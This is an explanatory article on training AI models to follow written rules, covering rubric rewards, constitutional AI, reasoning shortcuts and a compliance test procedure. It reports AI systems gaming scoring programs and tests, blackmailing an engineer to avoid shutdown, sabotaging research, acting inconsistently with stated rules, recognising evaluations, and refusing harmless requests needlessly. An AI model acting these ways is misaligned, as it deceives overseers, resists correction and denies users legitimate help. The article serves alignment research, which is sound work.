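The improvement from 91.7 to 97.1 comes entirely from fewer needless refusals. On safety alone, the model trained on human data did better. On 790 unsafe requests from real users, two classifiers flagged 4–5% of the answers from the model trained with rule-based rewards, about four times the share for the model trained on human data. The model with no safety training also has a higher F1 than the one that never gave an unsafe answer. A developer who regards Rule A as a strict prohibition would probably rank the second model higher.

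In the first attempt, the model trained with human data refused every harmless request in the test set. Only a third of the training comparisons for harmless requests included a refusal marked as bad, so the reward model learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Rule-based rewards avoid this problem because the grader penalises needless refusals directly, without relying on a dataset to contain enough examples of them.

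Everything depends on the grader. Averaged over the propositions, its accuracy rose with model size:

| Grader | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% |
| Small | 68.1% |
| Medium | 74.8% |
| Large | 93.6% |

The smallest grader was right less than half the time. The largest was right 99.6% of the time about whether an answer contained threatening language, but only 82.9% of the time about whether it fully complied with the request. A hard refusal involved 15 propositions, and if the largest grader's errors were independent, it would get all 15 right only about 37% of the time.

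Even so, the total reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one in only 0.28% of comparisons for hard refusals. This figure probably understates the error rate, because the researchers generated the answers to differ in known ways and used the same kind of grader to confirm that they did.

### Rubrics, and how rules compensate for each other

A rubric is a list of yes-or-no items for judging an answer, usually with a weight for each. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), every prompt has its own rubric. With cᵢ equal to 1 if the answer satisfies item *i* and 0 if it doesn't, the reward is:

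reward = Σ wᵢ · cᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Rubrics suit tasks such as medical advice, which have no single correct answer to check. But when a rubric adds the scores for two requirements joined by "and", satisfying one can make up for failing the other.

Suppose a user writes, "What's my colleague's home address? I want to send her a birthday card." The rubric has four items:

- The answer reveals neither her street nor her town (weight 2).
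- It suggests another way to get the card to her (weight 1).
- It offers some wording for the card (weight 1).
- It is friendly (weight 1).

A curt refusal scores 2/5, while an answer that reveals the address and does everything else scores 3/5. Now suppose someone tidies up the rubric by splitting the first item into "does not reveal her street" and "does not reveal her town", each with a weight of 2. The two new items together mean exactly what the old one did, but the scores change:

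| Answer | One item | Two items | Two items, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines curtly | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Reveals street and town, does the rest | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Reveals only the town, does the rest | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.43 |

Splitting the item doubled the rule's weight, so the curt refusal now scores higher than the full disclosure. It also introduced partial credit, so an answer that reveals only the town scores highest. Giving each new item a weight of 1 would restore the old total but leave the partial credit, and that answer would score 0.80. In the last column, the two items earn their combined weight only if both hold. This removes the partial credit, but the rule still counts double.

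Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a grader can score good answers above bad ones on every item, but by different amounts. If it gives a good answer and a bad one 0.9 and 0.6 on one item, and 0.95 and 0.05 on another, the second item contributes three times as much to the difference in reward.

#### Higher scores and worse answers

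Compensation can make a model's answers worse even as its rubric score rises. In a medical experiment, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on rubrics of this kind. The model's score on detailed rubrics for test questions rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for getting the important decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

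The trained model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in text.

The researchers could predict this before training by editing the untrained model's answers and recording how the reward changed. The numbers are percentage points:

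| Edit | Ordinary rubric | Items grouped | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Under the ordinary rubric, mentioning something without analysing it raised the score eight times as much as deleting the key advice lowered it. Other explanations had little support, because shortening the answers by 42% didn't restore the physicians' score and a different grader ranked the models the same way. Grouping the items without rewording them, and counting a group only if all its items held, recovered about a third of the loss.

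The full method, ProRubric, sorts a checklist into two to five groups and adds a failure clause to each, such as a ban on delaying urgent care. It produced a physicians' score of 36.8 and a rubric score of 35.0. Both were better than with the ordinary rubric, but the physicians' score was still far below the untrained model's. A high score in one group can also still offset a low score in another, because the group scores are added together.

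Grouping items changes how much reward a model gains by learning each one. If the items in a group are independent, raising the probability of one increases the expected reward in proportion to the probability that all the others hold. An easy item grouped with a critical one that holds 10% of the time can therefore add at most a tenth of the group's weight to the expected reward. The drawback is a sparser reward, since a group of ten items that each hold half the time receives its weight in only about one answer in 1,000.

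#### Gates for essential items

A designer can also treat some items as essential. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), items are scored from 0 to 1, and the whole reward drops to zero if any essential item scores below 0.5 or if two or more are only partly satisfied. One partly satisfied item is allowed, so whether a response that reveals only the town passes would depend on whether the grader gives it 0.4 or 0.5.

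*RUBAS* (2026), a method for training agents to act safely, scores an agent on each dimension of a rubric and combines the scores in a weighted average. Breaking a non-negotiable item gives that item's whole dimension a penalty score, but high scores on other dimensions can still offset it.

A gate that sets the whole reward to zero is closer to a strict prohibition than a flat penalty is, but neither gives an assistant a reason to admit a disclosure.

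In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) replace summed points with a statistical model from educational testing. The model treats the pattern of passes and failures as evidence about a single underlying quality. Across four sets of test criteria, language models trained this way scored 1.7 points higher on average than those trained on summed points.

The approach assumes that all the items reflect the same quality, but a prohibition may reflect a different one. If helpful, well-written answers disclose private data as often as poor ones do, compliance with Rule A provides little evidence about overall quality, so the statistical model will give the rule little weight.

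### Constitutional AI

Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022. In its first stage, a model answers a request, criticises its own answer in the light of a written principle, and revises it. The revised answers then serve as training examples. In the second stage, a model reads two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a preference model, which supplies the reward. A common loss for a preference model, with σ for the sigmoid function, is:

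−log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the other answer)

Only the difference between the scores matters, so no particular score marks the point at which an answer complies. Suppose one answer to a request for private data gives the full address and another gives only the street. The second gets the higher score because it fits Rule A better, although both break the rule.

A ranking has one advantage over a truth value because it can express a duty that applies after a breach. For example, it can place an admitted disclosure above a hidden one without the designer having to calculate a separate penalty for each.

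Mu and colleagues object that principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leave the definition of "harmful" to the model. That definition, the constitutive part of the rule, then comes from the judging model's earlier training, so another model may apply the same rule differently.

A model may also break a principle it states correctly. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, asked Llama 3.1 8B how it handles requests that encourage discrimination. It said it wouldn't respond to them, but when a user asked for an argument that people should ignore non-Western thinkers, it wrote one. The researchers then had models state a rule for each category of request, and rewarded answers that a panel of model judges found consistent with the rule. Harmful answers on a standard test fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, and refusals of harmless requests did not increase substantially.

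The same method can also train the stated rule to match the behaviour. After this training, another model could predict refusals from the stated rules with 92% accuracy, up from 36%. This is useful for auditing, but if both the rule and the behaviour can change, a model can become consistent by weakening its rule, much as a network can satisfy an implication by giving its antecedent a lower value. For example, a model whose stated rule is to help with everything, and which does so, is perfectly consistent. A developer who wants the model to follow a particular rule has to keep that rule fixed.

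### Training on the text of a policy or constitution

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains a model to reason about a written policy before it answers. A model first writes its reasoning and answer with the relevant policy in the prompt. A grader that also has the policy discards poor examples. The model then trains on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so it has to learn what the policy contains. Reinforcement learning follows, again with a grader that has the policy.

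With this method, the rules' logical connectives remain as steps in a written argument. A model can recall that Rule A has an exception for consent, check whether the person consented, and draw the conclusion. But the training doesn't guarantee that each step is valid, or that the answer follows from the reasoning.

Anthropic also trains directly on documents about its constitution. The January 2026 version of *Claude's constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, and the company treats it as the final authority on both. In an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) put its length at 20,000 words and discuss its use in both supervised and reinforcement learning. The announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, stresses that the document explains the reasons for each value.

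#### Do the reasons help?

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic and reported the results in *Teaching Claude Why*. In their tests, an AI agent has a goal and can reach it by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table gives the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 did so, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

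| Extra training | Amount of text | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

To get answers with more reasoning, the researchers added instructions to the prompt while a model wrote the examples, then removed those instructions before training. The model resists the temptation in every example in both sets, so the difference in results must come from something else in the answers. "Reasoning" here means the explanation in the visible answer, because the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning.

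The last row is the most relevant to written rules. In these examples, a user, not the AI, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm, and the model advises them. A model drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant section of the constitution. Without that rewriting, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%.

This training also produced the best results on a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, hardly ever resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than later models that were not trained on such dilemmas.

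#### Learning from documents

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on machine-written documents about the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

That result is surprising because the model learns from these documents by predicting the next token. Training on "Claude declines requests for private data" rewards it for writing that sentence, and whether it then declines such requests depends on generalisation.

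Some evidence suggests that the models did more than memorise the constitution. Those that recalled it better also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less often. But they still described "what Claude thinks" differently from "what you think", and a blackmail rate of 19% is high.

The researchers aren't sure which features of the stories matter. They don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards, and they see a need for ways to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

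More recent experience at the same company is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who show that some training data generalises much better than other data on a particular set of tests, but not that it generalises well enough. Lindsey's team now works partly on predicting how a given kind of training will affect a model's behaviour.

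### Laws as constitutions

A developer could use existing law instead of writing a constitution. *Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) gave models articles of the French penal code. One model sorts each request into themes such as fraud or disclosure of confidential information. The model under test then answers, criticises its answer using the relevant articles, and revises it. This doesn't change the model's weights, so it isn't a training method, but the revised answers could serve as training examples.

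GPT-5 rated 62.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's original answers to 1,000 adversarial requests as harmful. Revising the answers with the articles reduced this to 3.6%, while revising them with the principles from constitutional AI reduced it to 14.5%.

The law may not explain the whole result, because the instruction to revise also banned anything harmful or unethical, even in fiction, which goes well beyond the penal code. The article on confidential information covers only people who hold it because of their position, profession or a temporary assignment. An assistant that finds an electrician's home address on the web probably isn't covered, so this article couldn't replace Rule A.

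### Exact rules or explained principles?

One argument for exact rules is that models agree more about what they mean. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) of the technology company Cisco wrote and tested very detailed definitions for content moderation. Their definition of harassment runs to more than 300 lines, with required elements, exclusions and worked examples. When leading models from different companies applied such definitions to real conversations, they disagreed on fewer than 3 in 1,000. With paragraph-length definitions, they disagreed on as many as 66 in 1,000. The detailed definitions reduced disagreement by a factor of up to 57.

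The long definitions were harder for people to use than for models. Three human annotators disagreed on 301 of 1,000 conversations about non-violent crime, while three models disagreed on 84. Disagreements between models also help the definition's author find the passage to rewrite. But agreement doesn't make a definition right, and the study tested only labelling. A model trained with those labels might still learn something other than the definition.

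An exact definition also has to fit its setting. In *MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), language models learned rules from labelled documents for marking private information. The rules for court cases cover specific dates of births and deaths, while those for medical records cover named types of heart failure. The best learned rules outperformed standard tools in all three fields tested, but their F1 on medical records was only 26.7%, and each test used just 16 documents. As in Statutory AI, the weights stayed fixed and the rules went into the prompt. Anyone can read and correct such rules, which is much harder with a definition stored in a network's parameters.

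Without a stated rule, a model has to guess which features of the examples matter. Wynn and colleagues placed a new AI agent in a group whose members shared their answers only with agents that followed a hidden norm, such as including a particular symbol. The members also had irrelevant habits, such as using a made-up word. The better a newcomer followed the norm, the more of these habits it copied, even when the researchers penalised unnecessary imitation. The newcomers learned from context, without changes to their weights, but a model trained only on examples of good behaviour faces the same ambiguity.

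The argument for explaining principles is that no list of rules covers every situation. For example, the narrow version of Rule A allows the assistant to give out an address from a public register. Suppose a user writes that the electrician ruined his kitchen and that he wants to turn up at the man's house tonight. The formula permits the disclosure, but a model that has learned that the rule exists to protect people from unwanted contact at home has grounds to decline. The results from Kutasov and colleagues support this argument, since examples with reasons carried over to new situations much better than examples of correct behaviour alone.

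Users can also use the reason for a rule to argue for exceptions. If the purpose is to prevent unwanted contact, a user can claim that the colleague would love a surprise visit, and a model that applies the purpose instead of the rule may make an exception. An exact rule doesn't allow this, so it suits cases where one wrong exception does serious harm.

None of these studies trained the same model on an exact rule and on an explained principle with the same content, then compared breaches on cases that neither had listed. Berlin and Swanda measured how consistently models apply a definition, while Kutasov and colleagues measured how trained models act. For now, the choice between an exact rule and an explained principle can depend on the propositions involved. Rule B needs an exact check wherever a log records deletions and confirmations, because a program can apply it without interpreting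 anyone's motives. Rule A depends on what counts as private, so it needs both a detailed definition for the cases its author has already decided and an explanation for the others. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that teaching principles and showing examples of good behaviour worked best together.

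## Checking whether the trained model follows the rule as it was meant

Suppose a self-driving car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian ahead. A network looks at each dashcam image and gives values to *red* and *pedestrian*, and a fixed formula turns these values into a decision:

*stop* ↔ (*red* ∨ *pedestrian*)

The training images have only the labels "stop" and "go". If the network reports pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians, every decision is still right and the formula holds on every image. This is a reasoning shortcut, and neither the loss nor the accuracy of the decisions reveals it. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes what happens if the network is then used in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency. The network reports a pedestrian as a red light, so the ambulance drives on.

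### Several meanings, one optimum

Let g stand for the true values of the propositions in an image, and α(g) for the values that the network reports. The function β turns values into a decision by applying the formula. Training on decisions can't distinguish α from the correct mapping if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) uses this condition to count shortcuts. The driving example has four possible situations. With neither a red light nor a pedestrian, the car goes. In the other three (red light only, pedestrian only, both), it stops, and the decision is still right if the network predicts either of the other two stopping situations instead. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings from true to predicted situations, of which 26 are shortcuts. Collecting more images doesn't help, because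 all 27 give the right decision on every possible image.

Marconato and colleagues identify four conditions that determine the count:

- The formula. If the car had a different response to each of the four situations, only the correct mapping would remain.
- The training data. If no image shows a red light and a pedestrian together, the network can report anything at all in that situation, and the count rises to 3 × 3 × 4 = 36.
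- The training objective. A loss on decisions treats all 27 mappings as equally good, but an additional loss may not.
- The network's architecture. A network that sees the whole image can swap the two propositions. Two separate detectors, one that sees only the traffic light and one that sees only the road, can't.

To see how often shortcuts occur in practice, researchers trained networks to add two handwritten digits, using every possible pair of digits. For each of three methods, they collected 30 networks that had learned the sums almost perfectly. Shortcuts affected 83% of the networks trained with semantic loss, 97% of those trained with DeepProbLog and all the logic tensor networks. When the networks had to process each digit separately, shortcuts affected none of them under any of the three methods.

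### Finding shortcuts through symmetry

A designer can also look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) starts with four kinds of image that a network should read as 0, 1, 2 and 3, using each digit once. The rules require only that the first and fourth readings add up to 3, and that the second and third do too.

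The first reading can be any of the four digits, and it determines the fourth reading. The second can be either of the two digits left, and it determines the third. This gives 4 × 2 = 8 admissible mappings: 0123, 0213, 1032, 1302, 2031, 2301, 3120 and 3210. The extra seven come from symmetries in the rules. For example, exchanging 1 and 2 turns 0123 into 0213 without changing either sum.

Labels break the symmetry. If someone labels the first image as 0, only 0123 and 0213 remain, and a label for the second image settles the matter. (The paper's introduction says that four mappings remain after one label, but its appendix correctly gives two.)

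Checking only exchanges of two values can miss other mappings that satisfy the rules. Suppose the network reads three images as digits, and each digit must be one higher than the last, with 0 following 2. Exchanging any two digits breaks a rule, but 012, 120 and 201 are all admissible, so the network could shift every digit by one and still satisfy the rules. Takemura and colleagues therefore use a logic solver to search for any second mapping. Ruling one out is coNP-complete, so no fast method is likely to work for every set of rules, but the solver took about half a second or less on each of their eight test problems.

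One of these was a driving task with 21 propositions. The solver stopped at its limit of 10,000 shortcuts, and the repair method removed the shortcuts only after fixing the values of all 21 outputs. The test used a handful of made-up samples, so the full training data might leave fewer shortcuts.

### What the remedies cost and how well they work

Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, give formulas for the effect of two remedies. The first is to label the propositions themselves. The second is reconstruction, in which a further network has to redraw the input from the reported values, so different situations need different values. If n situations lead to the same decision and k of them have proposition labels, the number of mappings among them is:

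- n^(n−k) without reconstruction
- (n−k)! with reconstruction

In the driving example, n is 3 for "stop". The table applies these formulas and counts two other remedies in the same way:

| Added to the stop/go labels | Mappings left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| Proposition labels for one of the stopping situations | 9 |
| Reconstruction | 6 |
| The ambulance rule, with examples | 4 |
| Reconstruction and labels for one situation | 2 |
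| Separate detectors | 1 |

Reconstruction stops the network from merging situations, but the network can still swap them. The ambulance rule distinguishes a red light from a pedestrian, since only the pedestrian stops an ambulance in an emergency. But the network can still swap "pedestrian" with "pedestrian and red light", because the two always lead to the same decision.

Marconato and colleagues measured the effect of several remedies on how well networks recognised the propositions. These are their F1 scores for DeepProbLog:

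| Remedy | Main cost | Task | F1 without | F1 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition labels | Human annotation | Real driving scenes | 39.4 | 60.5 |
| A second rule, for products as well as sums | A second set of labels | Three pairs of digits | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| Reconstruction | A second network | Sums, 16 of 100 digit pairs | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reconstruction, digit labels and an entropy term | All of these together | Sums, 16 of 100 digit pairs | 0.1 | 96.2 |

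The entropy term encourages the network to use all the digits. The networks in the last three rows already processed each digit separately, so separate processing isn't enough when the training data leave out many combinations. In the last row, semantic loss with all three additions reached only 47.2.

On the driving scenes, labelling the propositions lowered the F1 score for the decisions from 71.4 to 68.2. A developer who compared only the decision scores would have chosen the network trained without those labels, even though it recognised what was in the scenes less accurately.

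A second rule worked best here, but a set of rules with only one solution doesn't guarantee that training will find it. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) trained networks on the sums 0+0, 0+1, 2+3 and 2+4, which leave three possible readings of the digits. Adding 0+2 leaves only the correct reading. With NeurASP, a system that trains networks through a logic solver, digit accuracy rose from 41% to 97%. With semantic loss, accuracy stayed at 19%, and adding two more sums raised it only to 27%.

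### Rules that hold because the antecedent is false

Another experiment by Takemura and Inoue shows that a network can have a perfect satisfaction rate for a rule without having learned anything from it. They removed the label from every image of a 6 and instead gave the network the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees. The table gives results on test images of 6s, with overall digit accuracy in the last column. DeepStochLog is an earlier system based on probabilistic grammars.

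| Method | Rotated 6 not read as 9 | 6 recognised | All digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33.0% | 0.0% | 88.4% |
| Semantic loss | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.1% |
| Logic tensor network | 99.6% | 7.8% | 60.5% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 77.7% | 92.3% | 96.7% |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0% | 97.7% | 97.0% |

The network trained with semantic loss satisfied the rule on every 6 but recognised none of them. It had learned never to predict a 9 in a rotated image, a behaviour that the gradient on the rule's antecedent can lead to.

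The new method adds a proposition for "this rule is broken" and trains it towards false. Takemura and Inoue attribute its success to its single network output per proposition, which they say forces the network to commit to an answer. Their formula doesn't clearly support this. If *a* is the antecedent and *c* the consequent, the new proposition has the value max(0, a − c), so the loss is the same as for the Łukasiewicz implication, and training on that also lowers the antecedent's value.

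The results also suggest that training lowered the truth value of the rule's antecedent. The network trained with the rule read only 22% of rotated 6s as 9s, compared with 67% for the network trained without it. The researchers acknowledge that NeurASP, which also has separate outputs, recognised no 6s. The method works on this task, but it is unclear why.

### Language models that satisfy the check

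According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, whether language models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense is still an open question. The survey cites a related 2025 finding that models that had to invent concepts and write programs with them could reach high accuracy even when the concepts didn't match their names.

When a grader or an automatic check scores a model's answers, the model can also exploit gaps between the check and its purpose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives direct evidence that training can cause this. In its medical experiment, the rubric score rose and the physicians' score fell.

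In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a more blatant form of the problem in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. It gave OpenAI's o3 automatically scored tasks. The model manipulated the score in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a larger set made up mostly of software tasks. The model could usually read the whole scoring program on the research tasks, which may explain much of the difference. In one run, o3 was supposed to speed up a calculation, but it found the answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned that.

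*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by breaking those instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark.

Both models are more than a year old, and neither study trained them, so the results don't show which part of their training was responsible. But the design of *ImpossibleBench* is useful for any rule. For Rule A, a developer could collect answers that pass the check but defeat the rule's purpose, such as one that apologises and then gives the address, and see whether they become more common during training.

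### A test procedure, applied to Rule A

The following five steps check for these problems. All the counts are invented.

The first step is to measure how often the model's actual answers satisfy the rule, instead of relying on the loss. Suppose one model declines each of 30 private requests with probability 0.9. Its average semantic loss is 0.11, and 10% of its answers will breach the rule. Another model declines 29 of the requests with probability 0.999 and the last with probability 0.01. Its average loss is higher, at 0.15, but only 3.4% of its answers will breach the rule.

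Step 2 is to count the cases in which the antecedent was true. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 requests, of which 30 ask for private data. It declines 10 of those and discloses the data in the other 20. The remaining 970 requests satisfy *private* → *decline* whatever the assistant does, so even an assistant that never declined would have a satisfaction rate of 97%. This assistant's rate is 98% (980 out of 1,000), but it followed the rule in only 10 of the 30 cases where the rule applied, or 33%.

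Thirty cases are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the 33% runs from about 19% to 51%, and even 30 correct refusals out of 30 would be consistent with a true breach rate of nearly 10%. The developer should add more private requests to the test and report compliance on private requests separately from needless refusals of harmless ones.

Step 3 is to compare the propositions with human labels. The counts in step 2 assume that someone knows which requests are private. Suppose a grader decides this instead and recognises only 12 of the 30, including the 10 that the assistant declined:

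| | Human labels | Grader's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Private requests | 30 | 12 |
| Declined | 10 | 10 |
| Satisfaction rate | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Compliance when private | 33% | 83% |

The grader misses the same requests as the assistant, so the assistant looks much better than it is. This can easily happen if both come from the same underlying model. People therefore need to label a sample of the requests that the grader classified as harmless, as well as those it classified as private.

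If a network has explicit outputs for its propositions and labels are scarce, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* suggests training several networks and comparing those outputs. If the networks make the same correct decisions but give different values for the propositions, at least one has learned a shortcut. Matching values don't prove that all the networks are right.

Step 4 is to score the same answers with an equivalent formula, because a fuzzy score that changes with the wording isn't a reliable measure of compliance. The developer could ask the grader whether each exchange satisfies "if the request is private, the answer declines it", then ask separately whether it contains "a private request that the answer does not decline". The two verdicts should always be opposite. If they agree on 15 exchanges out of 300, the grader is wrong at least once on each of those 15.

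Step 5 is to test the model in situations that differ from the training data. Suppose further training raises compliance to 95% on direct questions such as "Where does she live?", but compliance is only 40% when the developer puts the same requests inside emails that the assistant has to answer. The assistant has probably learned to recognise a type of question instead of private data.

Pairs of cases that differ in one fact are especially informative. If Rule A has an exception for consent, an assistant that answers the same way with and without consent isn't applying the exception. Some cases should also let the assistant make the exception apply through its own actions, because counting violations doesn't detect this kind of norm avoidance.

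The rule's author should decide the right verdicts for these new cases without looking at the formula. The first four steps can all give good results even if the formula is wrong, because they use it as the standard for correctness.

Another good test is to reuse a proposition in a different rule. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes an agent that must collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before it reaches a door. The agent can swap the meanings of *pickaxe* and *gem* without losing reward. A new task that needs only the gem would expose the mistake.

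### When the model recognises the test

All five steps assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes good test results weaker evidence about real use, though it doesn't show that the model would have acted differently if it hadn't considered this.

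More realistic tests may help, but a developer can't be sure that a model will mistake them for real use, so it is worth repeating steps 2 and 3 on a sample of real conversations, with suitable privacy protection. A program can do this for Rule B from the ordinary logs, but for Rule A people have to find the private requests among many more harmless ones. If 3% of requests are private, they need to read about 10,000 conversations to find 300. A grader can safely narrow the search only if people also check a sample of the conversations it leaves out.
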